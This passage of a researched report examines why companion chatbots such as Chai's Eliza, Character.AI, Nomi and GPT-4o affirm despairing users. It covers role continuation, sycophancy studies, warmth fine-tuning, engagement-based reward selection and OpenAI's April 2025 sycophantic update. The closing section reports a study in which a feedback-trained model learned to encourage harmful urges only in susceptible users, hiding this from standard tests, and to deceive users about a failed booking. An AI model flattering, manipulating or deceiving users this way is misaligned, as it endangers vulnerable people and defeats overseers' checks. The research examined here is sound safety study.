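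The statement also mentions post-training, which covers anything developers do to a model after pre-training. This can include instruction tuning or tuning on character dialogue, and Character.AI did not specify which it had done.

### What four companies told the Australian regulator

For 2025 there is a more systematic source. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports what four providers declared about the models they had in production between July and September of that year. eSafety did not test the answers. It sorted the models by who had made and tuned them:

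| App | Proprietary | Commercial baseline | Commercial fine-tuned | Community fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chai | 44% | 22% | 33% | none |
| Character.AI | 33% | none | 52% | 15% |
| Nomi | 17% | 67% | none | 17% |
| Chub AI | none | none | none | 100% |

A commercial baseline model is one that a company uses exactly as its maker released it. It may already have had instruction tuning, so the term does not mean the same as "base model". Community fine-tuned models are ones that members of a site such as Hugging Face have adapted and shared. Chub AI had tuned 56% of its models further.

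The percentages are shares of each app's models, not of its conversations. An app that wrote every reply with one proprietary model and used four bought-in models for pictures and voices would be listed as 20% proprietary. Nomi seems similar. Two thirds of its models were unmodified commercial ones, but eSafety refers to a "main proprietary model", and Nomi's answers describe training its own language model to respond to distressed users. Most of Nomi's conversations probably ran on that model, although it belongs to the smallest category in Nomi's row.

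Something similar seems to hold for Chai. eSafety classed 67% of Chai's models as something other than text, image or video models, a group that includes text-to-speech and safety-checking models. The remaining third were text, image or video models. Proprietary models made up 44% of the total, and eSafety counted three quarters of them as text, image or video models, which is also a third of the total. If both counts use the same definition, every model that could have written a reply on Chai was proprietary, and the commercial models did other jobs.

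Nomi's proprietary model must be built on another developer's model, because Nomi told eSafety that it does no pre-training. The published findings do not name the underlying model. Nomi also disclosed that it uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes its training closer to a frontier laboratory's than anything documented for Eliza. But Nomi's declaration covers the summer of 2025, at least several months after Nowatzki's conversations with Erin.

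The totals are also missing, but Chai's percentages are all close to multiples of one-ninth, which could mean as few as nine models. Chai Research claims to serve hundreds of language models that it trained in-house. That claim is hard to reconcile with such a low count unless Chai counted many variants as one model when it answered the regulator.

### Instruction tuning and size

Of the systems linked to crises, only ChatGPT was clearly instruction-tuned. EleutherAI says GPT-J responds differently from ChatGPT because ChatGPT was trained on human feedback. Nomi's model had been trained on feedback by 2025, and the unknown model it started from may well have been instruction-tuned already. Character.AI's models were post-trained in an unspecified way. No published evidence suggests that Replika's models in 2021 or Chai's in early 2023 were instruction-tuned, and the one Chai model with a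 public description was not.

This is a problem for the claim that instruction tuning caused the harm, because Sarai's and Eliza's messages are among the best documented in the record. Either those two cases had a different cause, or the claim must extend to language models more generally, including ones that had only learned to continue text.

Whether the apps are still small depends on the app and the measure. Nomi's maker had seven employees in 2025. Chai moved to a 13-billion-parameter model in April 2023, to ten 24-billion-parameter models in October 2024, and to two 235-billion-parameter models in December 2025. Chai Research reports annual revenue of $70 million in 2026 and a cluster of 5,000 graphics processors.

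Chai's newest models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Chai labels them "235B A22B", which normally means 235 billion parameters in total, with 22 billion active for each token. They therefore have nearly forty times as many parameters as GPT-J but need a little under four times as much computation per token. The label also matches Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model from Alibaba, so Chai may have adapted that model, though its timeline does not name a base model.

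A single conversation on Chai may now involve more than one model. Beauchamp told Latent Space that the company mixes models, for example by sending half of the requests to a smart model and half to a funny one. Outside developers can also submit models, and Chai shows each one to 5,000 users for rating. To investigate a death linked to the app today, an investigator would need a record of which model wrote each message.

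"Non-frontier" still fits better than "small", because none of these companies is known to have trained a model that matched the best of its time across the board. Chai Research does claim, in *CHAI SECURES INVESTMENT*, that its ten-model blend gets over 60% better user engagement than OpenAI's GPT-4o. But engagement measures how much people use the app, and a model can do well on it without being more capable or safer in a crisis.

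## Why language models agree with users and stay in role

A language model can affirm a despairing user for at least two reasons. It may continue the text in the style already set, so a dark romance gets a dark romantic reply. Or its developers may have trained it on human approval, and people tend to approve of replies that agree with them.

Role continuation requires only a base model and some text to continue, so it could have shaped the replies of the fiction-tuned GPT-J behind Eliza. Approval training requires a later stage that changes the model based on people's preferences. Eliza's model is not known to have had this stage, although Chai's reward model could still have favoured agreeable replies.

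### How a base model stays in role

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains why a chatbot built from a base model stays in role. The developer writes a preamble that describes a character, adds sample dialogue set out like a play, and then alternates the user's messages with the model's continuations. The model is still continuing a document, and if it has learned its training text well, the most likely continuation is what a person matching that description would say next.

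A language model's training text includes novels, screenplays and biographies, which give it a large stock of characters and plots to draw on when it plays a role. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of the love triangle, a plot so familiar that a suitably prompted chatbot will start to play the rejected lover. They published this in May 2023, about two months after La Libre printed the chatbot Eliza's remark that Pierre loved it more than his wife.

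The preamble is short and the conversation can be very long, so what the user writes gradually extends or overwrites the character. A user can accidentally draw the chatbot into a role its designers never intended. This effect was probably strong with GPT-J, whose short input limit left little room for anything but recent conversation.

Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improvising actor and illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Each reply only has to fit the text before it, so the model never commits to one object or, in the same way, to one character. Their paper is a conceptual argument, so it explains how a reply like Eliza's could arise but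 not how often one would.

### How approval teaches agreement

The second mechanism depends on raters preferring replies that share their views. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this tendency in human preference data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. According to the summary of their findings in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026), matching the user's stated views was among the features that best predicted which reply people preferred, and optimising replies against a model of those preferences could increase several forms of sycophancy. This is good evidence that training on human approval can make a model agree with users, but it leaves open how much of a finished model's agreement comes from that training.

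### One message by both routes

Suppose a user has spent some weeks writing a gothic love story with a character called Mara. One night the user types that everyone would be better off without them and that only Mara understands.

A base model treats this as the next line of the story. The earlier pages contain many vows and depict a hostile world, so a probable continuation is for Mara to say that the others never deserved the user and that the two of them belong together. She is unlikely to give a helpline number, because lovers in gothic novels don't do that. The prediction doesn't depend on whether the user will like the reply.

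Without the Mara persona, an assistant trained on approval may well answer the same message by saying that the feeling makes complete sense and that the people around the user have let them down, unless its developers also trained it to handle such messages differently. It would answer this way because earlier raters liked to hear that their feelings made sense. This would be a decent reply to someone having an ordinary bad evening, but here it also confirms the user's belief that everyone would be better off without them.

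The two replies sound alike, so a transcript that ended there would not show which mechanism had produced them. The replies would differ if the user's mood changed. If the user wrote the next morning that they had called a friend and felt better, the assistant would be pleased for them, since it follows the user's lead, while Mara, who is still in a dark romance, might be jealous of the friend.

This helps a little in interpreting the published excerpts. Eliza's jealousy of Claire doesn't echo any opinion Pierre is known to have expressed. The character that De Standaard's reporter created on Chai proposed crime and killing to a user who had only described being depressed. Both look more like turns in a plot than flattery. Eliza's failure to contradict Pierre's climate fears would fit either mechanism.

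### The first measurements

Researchers usually measure agreement by asking a model the same question with and without the user's opinion. These tests follow the approach Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). A fictional user gives a short biography that reveals their views, then asks a question about politics, philosophy or language research with two possible answers. A model that didn't favor the user's view would match it about half the time. The team tested models of up to 52 billion parameters with varying amounts of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Larger models agreed more, and the amount of RLHF made little difference. Even models with no RLHF had a strong tendency to agree. The team called this "worrying yet perhaps expected", because internet forums are full of people talking to others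 who share their views.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2023), in *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, found this result startling because a base model has no obvious way to know that the "Assistant" in its prompt shares the user's opinions. When nostalgebraist ran the questions about language research on OpenAI's models, the base models showed almost no tendency to agree with the user. The GPT-3 model davinci agreed 53.7% of the time, and the newer davinci-002 agreed 53.5% of the time. Agreement did not grow with size. Two of OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, clearly tended to agree with the user.

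A co-author of the 2022 paper suggested that the two sides had measured different things. nostalgebraist had averaged the probability of the agreeing answer, while Perez's team had counted the questions on which that answer was more probable. A model that always gives the agreeing answer a probability of 51% would score 51% by the first method and 100% by the second. But when nostalgebraist tried the second method, the results barely changed. Another reader noticed that the prompts lacked the phrase "I believe the best answer is", and restoring it moved davinci to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%. A reader with access to GPT-4's base model also got 56.7%. Somebody then asked whether Anthropic's models without feedback training were true base models, but Perez had already said that they had no extra tuning of the kind suspected. The exchange ended without an explanation for the difference between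 the two companies' models.

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a third family of models. They put 1,000 questions from each of the same three sets to PaLM, a series of base models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and to its instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM. Agreement with users rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10% from 62 to 540 billion. Instruction tuning raised it at every size, by 26% on average for the smallest model. This tuning used tasks written as instructions and didn't reward human approval, so approval can't be the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues suspected that such data never teaches a model to tell a user's opinions from a user's instructions.

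They also wrote 2,500 plainly false sums. When no user opinion was given, all but the smallest Flan-PaLM model rejected nearly all of them. When the user claimed to believe the sum, the models tended to agree. A short round of extra training, on examples where a claim's truth didn't depend on the user's opinion, mostly stopped this in the larger models. The 8-billion-parameter model instead began to agree with every false sum. So a little extra training can remove some agreement, at least when the question has a correct answer and the model is large enough to produce it.

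As of the end of 2023, Anthropic's base models agreed with users, OpenAI's hardly did, and PaLM's agreed more as they got larger. Of these, OpenAI's davinci is probably the most similar to GPT-J. If GPT-J behaved like davinci, Eliza's model had little tendency to agree with Pierre for agreement's sake, and the story they were writing together would have to explain more of its behavior.

### The same model at each stage of training

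Researchers in 2026 could test the question more directly, because some developers now release a copy of a model after every stage of training. Preference training, which often follows instruction tuning, uses pairs of replies with one marked as better. Researchers can test each copy to see at which stage the tendency to agree with users appears.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 such copies from five model lineages, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters in the main experiments. They asked multiple-choice questions and read off the probability of each option. For a model's own answer a and a suggested answer x, its lead is

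lead = log P(a) − log P(x).

A suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" shrinks this lead by an amount called the push. The answer can change to the suggested one only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and the suggested wrong answer 20%, a lead of about 1.4. A push of 1 leaves the right answer ahead, at about 60%, and a push of 2 drops it to about 35%. A model can therefore resist a suggestion either because it gives the suggestion little weight or because its original answer had a large lead, and a count of changed answers doesn't show which.

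Yao and colleagues separated the two quantities and found two kinds of agreement. Every base model already moved towards a claim in its prompt, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger described as usually wrong. Much of this was suggestion, since a sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's statement. Instruction-tuned and preference-trained versions ranked the sources in nearly the same order but had much larger leads, so they changed their answers less often, though they did not necessarily give the claim less weight.

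The other kind appeared when the user replied to the model's answer by saying they didn't think it was right and asking if it was sure. The base models the researchers could test mostly kept their answers. Every tuned version gave up correct answers more often than its base, and most released models did so on over half of the questions where the correct answer had only a small lead. When the user named an alternative, the tuned models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had first got right. Several gave up high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones.

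In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute more of the sycophancy to tuning. They gave base and tuned models from five families seven kinds of misleading cue, such as a suggested answer or a false earlier reply. The base version of Llama 3.1 changed a correct answer to the suggested wrong one 11 times, while the tuned version did so about 5,950 times. The gap was nearly as wide in three other families. Yao and colleagues regard this as compatible with their own results, because a model can be pushed toward an answer without changing the one it gives. That doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, since their own base models changed answers in a single message more often than the tuned ones. Different prompts may explain the rest.

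Qwen2.5 was the exception in the study by Gupta and colleagues, because its base model followed the cues more often than its tuned version. Its developers had used instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. Gupta's team couldn't test whether this caused the result. If it did, a current base model may learn an assistant's behavior before it is tuned. This could not have happened with GPT-J, because its training data predates such assistants.

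Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, added a test of social sycophancy that is closer to a conversation about despair than multiple-choice questions are. It uses open-ended requests for advice and accounts of personal conflicts. A second model judged whether each reply validated the user's feelings, avoided direct guidance or accepted the user's premise without question. They ran this test and two others on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the three models' average scores, where a higher score means more sycophancy.

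| Test | Base | Instruction-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validates and accommodates the user in personal matters | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

The jump in the last row comes at instruction tuning, and preference training adds almost nothing to it. Within that test, validation of feelings and avoidance of direct advice rise sharply with instruction tuning, but acceptance of the user's premise is already strong in the base models and changes little afterwards. For a user in crisis, accepting the premise may be the more dangerous habit, because even a cold reply can take for granted that the user is a burden.

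Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and tested it by adding it to the models' activity as they generated text. This roughly doubled the sycophancy scores of SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 but barely changed OLMo 3's. The datasets that activated the pattern most strongly all came from instruction tuning, and those about personas tended to score higher than the others. However, frontier models that had gone through preference training wrote a sizable part of that data, so the study can't rule out that human approval influenced it indirectly.

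The first row of the table is hard to reconcile with the study by Yao and colleagues, where base models were steadier. The tests differed, since Yang's team escalated from a simple objection to reasons and citations, which give a base model much more text to continue in the user's direction. Base models also produced more malformed replies. The researchers filtered these out, but the remaining replies are hard to judge.

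Preference training can still do harm of its own. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used eleven different objections to challenge OLMo 3 on 1,000 questions it had first answered correctly. The model gave in 12% of the time after instruction tuning and 32% of the time after preference training. They found no example in the preference data of a model giving in to a user.

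In about half of the preference pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred reply and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected reply. The large model gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave way 35% of the time, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels reduced that to 0.6%. The trained model seems to have picked up this tendency from thousands of harmless-looking replies. This isn't quite approval training as people usually describe it, because it didn't depend on human raters enjoying agreement.

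All three research teams also tested Tülu 3, and each found that preference training slightly reduced its tendency to give up correct answers. When Blank and colleagues repeated preference training with replies from the two Qwen models, it gave up correct answers more than twice as often. The effect of preference training therefore depends on how it is done.

Base models from several developers move towards claims in the text and accept the premises they are given, so this more basic form of agreement does not require instruction tuning. Tuning adds a good deal of emotional validation and, in most of these tests, a tendency to back down when the user objects, though the evidence on backing down is mixed. The broad alignment reading usually treats the problem as a property of instruction-tuned models, which describes only these additions. La Libre reported that the chatbot Eliza took up Pierre's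 premises and built on them, which base models can already do. None of these tests covered weeks-long conversations or models tuned on fiction, so applying the results to Eliza is an inference.

### Training a model to be warm

Companion companies want their models to be warm, but they rarely set out to make them agree with people. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else changes when a model is trained to be warm. They reasoned that people often soften or avoid the truth to protect a relationship, so warm language and accommodation probably occur together in the text models learn from.

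The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* describes an experiment using 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, which contained 3,667 replies. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style without changing its facts. The published instructions were to make the replies sound as if they came from "someone's closest and most supportive friend", with sincere reassurance, validation of feelings and an inclusive "we". The same instructions could describe a companion persona. The researchers then fine-tuned five models on the new replies, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, and compared each with its original.

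The tests covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, with 125 questions on conspiracy theories and 500 on each of the other topics. The original models made errors on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

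The researchers then changed the user's message. When it included a false belief, for instance that the capital of France is London, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and they were about 40% more likely to affirm the belief. Sadness widened the gap even without a false belief, which matters because sad users most need a companion to be reliable. The gap was 7.4 points on plain questions and 11.9 points when the user also said they were feeling down. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

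Because any fine-tuning can damage a model, the team also trained three of the models, as a control, on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, emotionally neutral style. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. Fine-tuning itself therefore did not cause the effect, although the cold and warm replies may have differed in more than warmth. The warm models also kept their scores in general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length barely reduced the effect.

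Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates, so a company that checked its new persona only by counting refusals would have seen nothing wrong.

The researchers skipped the warmth training for three of the models and instructed them to be warm instead. Accuracy also fell, though by less and not as consistently. Companion apps use both training and instructions. This evidence suggests that either can make a model agree more with a sad user, and neither requires a reward model or a frontier laboratory's budget. The results give the design reading some support, because choosing a persona changed how the models behaved while their general abilities stayed much the same.

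Ibrahim and colleagues caution that real conversations may seldom combine sadness with a factual question, and that a company with better training methods might avoid the trade-off. They tested mainly questions with correct answers, although they report early signs that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice. All five models were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show what warmth would do to a model like Eliza's. It is more informative about today's apps, some of which adapt models that other companies have already tuned.

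### Does greater capability help?

Studies of model size seem to contradict one another. Perez's team found more agreement with users in larger models, as did Wei and colleagues. But De Marez and colleagues tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters and found that larger instruction-tuned models were more robust to social pressure. They offered each model a true answer and a plausible false one, then added social pressure towards the false one. Models changed their choice 17% of the time when the user was very unsure of the false answer, and 47% of the time when the user was very sure. Claiming to be a professor without endorsing an answer had almost no effect.

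Instruction tuning made the model more robust in 17 of 23 matched pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and when tuning made a small model less robust, the drop tended to be large. The improvement came almost entirely from a larger lead for the true answer. Tuned models were not detectably better at resisting the pressure relative to their own confidence. A company that runs a very small tuned model to save money shouldn't assume that tuning has made it safer in this respect.

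Blank and colleagues found the opposite pattern when the user objected to the model's answer. Larger models were often more sycophantic, and the gap between the two Qwen3 models was very large. De Marez and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models. The most likely explanation is that size helps a model hold on to a fact when the question includes a false claim, but doesn't help, and may even hurt, when the user disagrees with its answer. High confidence doesn't always prevent a model from giving in either. De Marez and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that GPT-4 still switched answers after stating 98.9% confidence.

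Agreeing with a user sometimes requires ability. In the biography test, a model has to work out which answer the user would choose before it can give the same one. Wei and colleagues suggest that this may be why their larger models agreed more. A weaker model may miss a hint that a stronger one follows.

So greater capability mostly changes the form of the problem. A more capable model makes fewer simple factual errors under pressure, which helps people asking about medicine. But knowing more facts offers little protection when the question is whether everyone would be better off without the user, because that question has no well-known answer for the model to rely on. Greater capability doesn't weaken role continuation either, since a model that has learned its training text better will also write a more convincing Mara. It could recognise more reliably that the user is in danger, but its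 reply would improve only if its training or the app led it to leave the role.

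## Training and selecting replies for what users like

A company can score its chatbot's replies and favour the ones users seem to like. It can use the scores to choose among replies, as Chai did in 2023, or to train the model. In both cases, someone has to decide what counts as liking a reply, and that decision affects how the system treats a reply that helps a distressed user put the phone down.

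### Chai's three stages

Irvine and colleagues modelled their method on InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Like OpenAI, Chai began with fine-tuning and then trained a reward model, but it fine-tuned on fiction and took its labels from users' behaviour instead of paid contractors' rankings. In the third stage, best-of-N selection with N = 4 replaced reinforcement learning:

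r = argmax R(r′), for r′ in {r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄}.

Here R is the score from the reward model. In most tests, that model had 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the language model whose replies it scored.

Chai tried three kinds of label. One came from star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies. Another marked a reply as bad if the user pressed the button for a fresh answer. The label that lengthened conversations most depended on whether the user kept talking. In a conversation with L replies, reply number i gets the label

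y = 1 if i ≤ L − K, and y = 0 if i > L − K,

so the last K replies count as failures. (The printed formula puts one reply in both groups, but the explanation beside it makes the intention clear.) Chai tried K = 1, 2, 4 and 8, and settled on 2.

Suppose a character sends six replies to a user in crisis. In the first four, it asks what is wrong and agrees that other people have been cruel. In the fifth, it asks whether anyone is nearby, and in the sixth, it suggests ringing the user's sister. The user closes the app, rings her, and doesn't return. With K = 2, the four replies that kept the user talking get a 1, and the two that led to the phone call get a 0. The labels would be the same if the user had left out of boredom or to attempt suicide.

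This is an inference from the formula, and Irvine and colleagues report no finding about users in crisis. A single label also has little effect among millions, and most of the reward model's examples came from people who weren't in crisis. The model would learn to give lower scores to suggestions to call someone only if those suggestions ended conversations more often than other replies did. If it did learn this, however, nothing in the label would correct the mistake.

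The same conversation scores better under the button label. The sixth reply counts as a success because the user never asked for another version of it.

### What the tests measured

To test a reward model, Chai randomly assigned some users to the plain chatbot and others to the same chatbot with the reward model choosing its replies. Most tests followed users for about twelve hours and compared the two groups' average conversation length. Chai then tested the more promising reward models for thirty days on new users, with at least 10,000 in each group. The table gives the results of one such test as changes relative to the plain chatbot.

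| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies users regenerated | Users who came back on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The last figure, 30.3 ± 4.5%, is the paper's main result. If 100 new users of the plain chatbot came back on day 30, about 130 would come back from an equally large group using the chatbot with the reward model. Irvine and colleagues don't give the underlying rates, so the share of users who stayed is unknown.

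In the middle row, predicting the button press alone raised retention twice as much as predicting a longer conversation, and the result was within the margin of error of the best. So Chai could probably have gotten most of the commercial gain without marking down replies that end a conversation. But the button label isn't safe either, because a user who doesn't want to hear about a helpline can press the button, and that counts against the suggestion.

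According to the abstract, conversations also became up to 70% longer, but the largest gains in the body of the paper are about 51%, and 54% when Chai also switched to the Pygmalion language model. The abstract's figure may combine the 51% gain with a gain of nearly 14% from a separate test, which drew sixteen candidate replies instead of four. Multiplied together, the two give an increase of about 71%. If so, the figure doesn't describe Chai's default system, which stayed at four candidates, partly to avoid delay. Each second of added delay shortened conversations by about 3%.

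The paper's text is unfinished. It gives one improvement as "a further X%", says a dataset is limited to "X M samples", and still contains a reminder to add a line about a hypothesis. These gaps don't affect the retention figures, but they suggest that nobody checked the paper carefully before Chai posted it.

A more serious limit, described in the appendix, is that Chai's main measure of quality averaged only over conversations of at most 100 messages. Of the 531,044 conversations recorded for 25 October 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, while 1.2%, or about 6,400, had more than 500, and a few had more than 5,000. The cutoff was statistically reasonable because the longest conversations would have skewed the average, but it means that a long attachment like Pierre's to Eliza would probably have been left out.

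Chai did not measure users' welfare. It counted messages, regenerated replies, star ratings and returning users, all of which can improve whether users are getting better or worse. The star ratings were the closest of these to a user's judgement. A reward model that targeted the top rating lengthened conversations by only 1.2 ± 2.5%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Users gave the top rating 84% of the time, so the label may have carried little information, but the result is also a reason not to assume that people keep talking because they think the replies are good.

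### How much can one choice in four change?

Selection changes a chatbot less than it may seem to. Write F(r) for the probability that a random candidate scores no higher than reply r, and F⁻(r) for the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two different replies have the same score, the system sends r when all N candidates score no higher than r and at least one of them is r. The probability of this is

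P_N(r) = F(r)^N − F⁻(r)^N.

Researchers measure how far this is from the model's own distribution P with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln[P_N(r) / P(r)] over the replies that the system sends. The unit is the nat. For many years they used a simple formula for best-of-N selection as though it were exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound:

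KL ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 4, this is 1.386 − 0.75, or 0.64 nats. The true value is lower when the model often writes the same reply twice. For a model with only two equally likely replies, it is about 0.46 nats.

A shift of 0.64 nats means that a reply the system sends is about 1.9 times as likely, on a geometric average, as it would have been without selection. Beirami and colleagues also show that, when the reward model scores both replies, the chosen one can beat a random one at most N/(N + 1) of the time. For four candidates that limit is 80%, compared with 50% for random choice.

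Reinforcement learning usually moves a model much further from its starting point than best-of-N does, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But the distances aren't directly comparable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that best-of-N gains more reward per nat of distance than reinforcement learning does, and that it sooner reaches the point where the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

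Chai's reward model could only select from replies the language model wrote, and with four candidates, selection can make any given reply at most four times as likely. If the reward model selected Eliza's worst lines, the fiction-tuned GPT-J must already have been producing lines like them at a noticeable rate.

KL divergence can't show that the selection was harmless, because it measures the size of a shift and not its direction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) states that best-of-N amplifies a bad behaviour when that behaviour is over-represented among the highest-scoring replies. The next table shows the two extremes for N = 4, in which the reward model always ranks one kind of reply either above or below all others.

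| How often the model writes this kind of reply | How often users see it, if always ranked first | How often users see it, if always ranked last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.9% | almost never |
| 10% | 34% | 0.01% |
| 25% | 68% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 94% | 6% |

Selection is much better at removing replies than at promoting them. Suppose the language model suggests ringing a friend in a quarter of its candidates. If the reward model always ranks that suggestion last, the user sees it only when all four candidates contain it, about once in 250 times. The suggestion almost disappears, but the KL divergence is only about 0.27 nats. A real reward model wouldn't be so consistent, but a small KL divergence still can't rule out this kind of damage. For a suicidal user, losing helpful replies may matter more than getting more harmful ones.

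The bound also applies only to a single reply. The bounds add up over a conversation, so fifty replies allow a shift of up to 32 nats, and each chosen reply becomes part of the text that the model continues. If the reward model scores intimate replies slightly higher, each round can start from a more intimate conversation than the last. This mild selection produced the 30% gain in retention in Chai's own tests, which is the best evidence that small choices can have large effects.

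### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, shows what can happen when a frontier laboratory trains on users' reactions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

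OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning that combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The relative weights of these signals shape the result. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had found each of those other changes beneficial by itself.

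The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were probably a large part of the cause, but OpenAI's account doesn't compare the model with a version trained without them. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is firmer, reporting that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

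According to the investigation, OpenAI also drew on users' reactions when choosing which model to release. It had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful and tried them on some users. Users preferred the replies of one version, known inside the company as HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. This resembles Chai's selection, except that OpenAI was choosing among whole models and Chai among single replies.

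The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in exaggerated language. OpenAI confirms that some expert testers had doubts, and that it launched the model anyway because users in the trial liked it. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. Its safety tests covered questions about suicide, but the tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

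OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if satisfaction means that people still approve of a conversation months later, but it may not help if satisfaction means that they keep coming back. Return visits are close to what Chai measured on day 30, and HH did well on daily returns.

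The withdrawal didn't fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared to include that version when he called the last couple of updates too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. In August the company released GPT-5, which validated users less. Outside psychiatrists judged it safer, but some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A spokesperson said that the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful to people.

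This episode supports the narrow alignment reading for ChatGPT, because a change in training made the behaviour much worse within one update. It doesn't show that the problem is limited to frontier laboratories, since Chai was already collecting labels from its users by 2022, with a far smaller model and far less money.

### Learning to single out susceptible users

Small models can also learn worse behaviour than flattery from user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They cite Chai's paper as an example of companies already optimising for user feedback.

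In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, a second language model rated the replies as a user might, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings before the next round. In one of the four settings, users told a therapist-like chatbot about harmful urges, such as the urge to use drugs again. The original model had safety training and almost always answered well. When all the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage these urges.

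That assumption is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues also tested a mix in which 98% of users rewarded good advice and 2% rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The background notes for that 2% included hints that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give sound advice to the 98% and to encourage the harmful behaviour in the others. It did this even when the notes didn't reveal who was gullible, as long as some other cue separated the groups.

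This kind of harm is hard to see in averages. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A company that looked at a sample of ordinary conversations would also see mostly good replies.

The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples, even until they made up three quarters of the training data, reduced the harmful behaviour very little, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. But in a setting where a travel chatbot's booking tool failed, this filtering stopped the model from lying about the booking and led it to talk users out of the trip instead. Harmful behaviour rose in the same way in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

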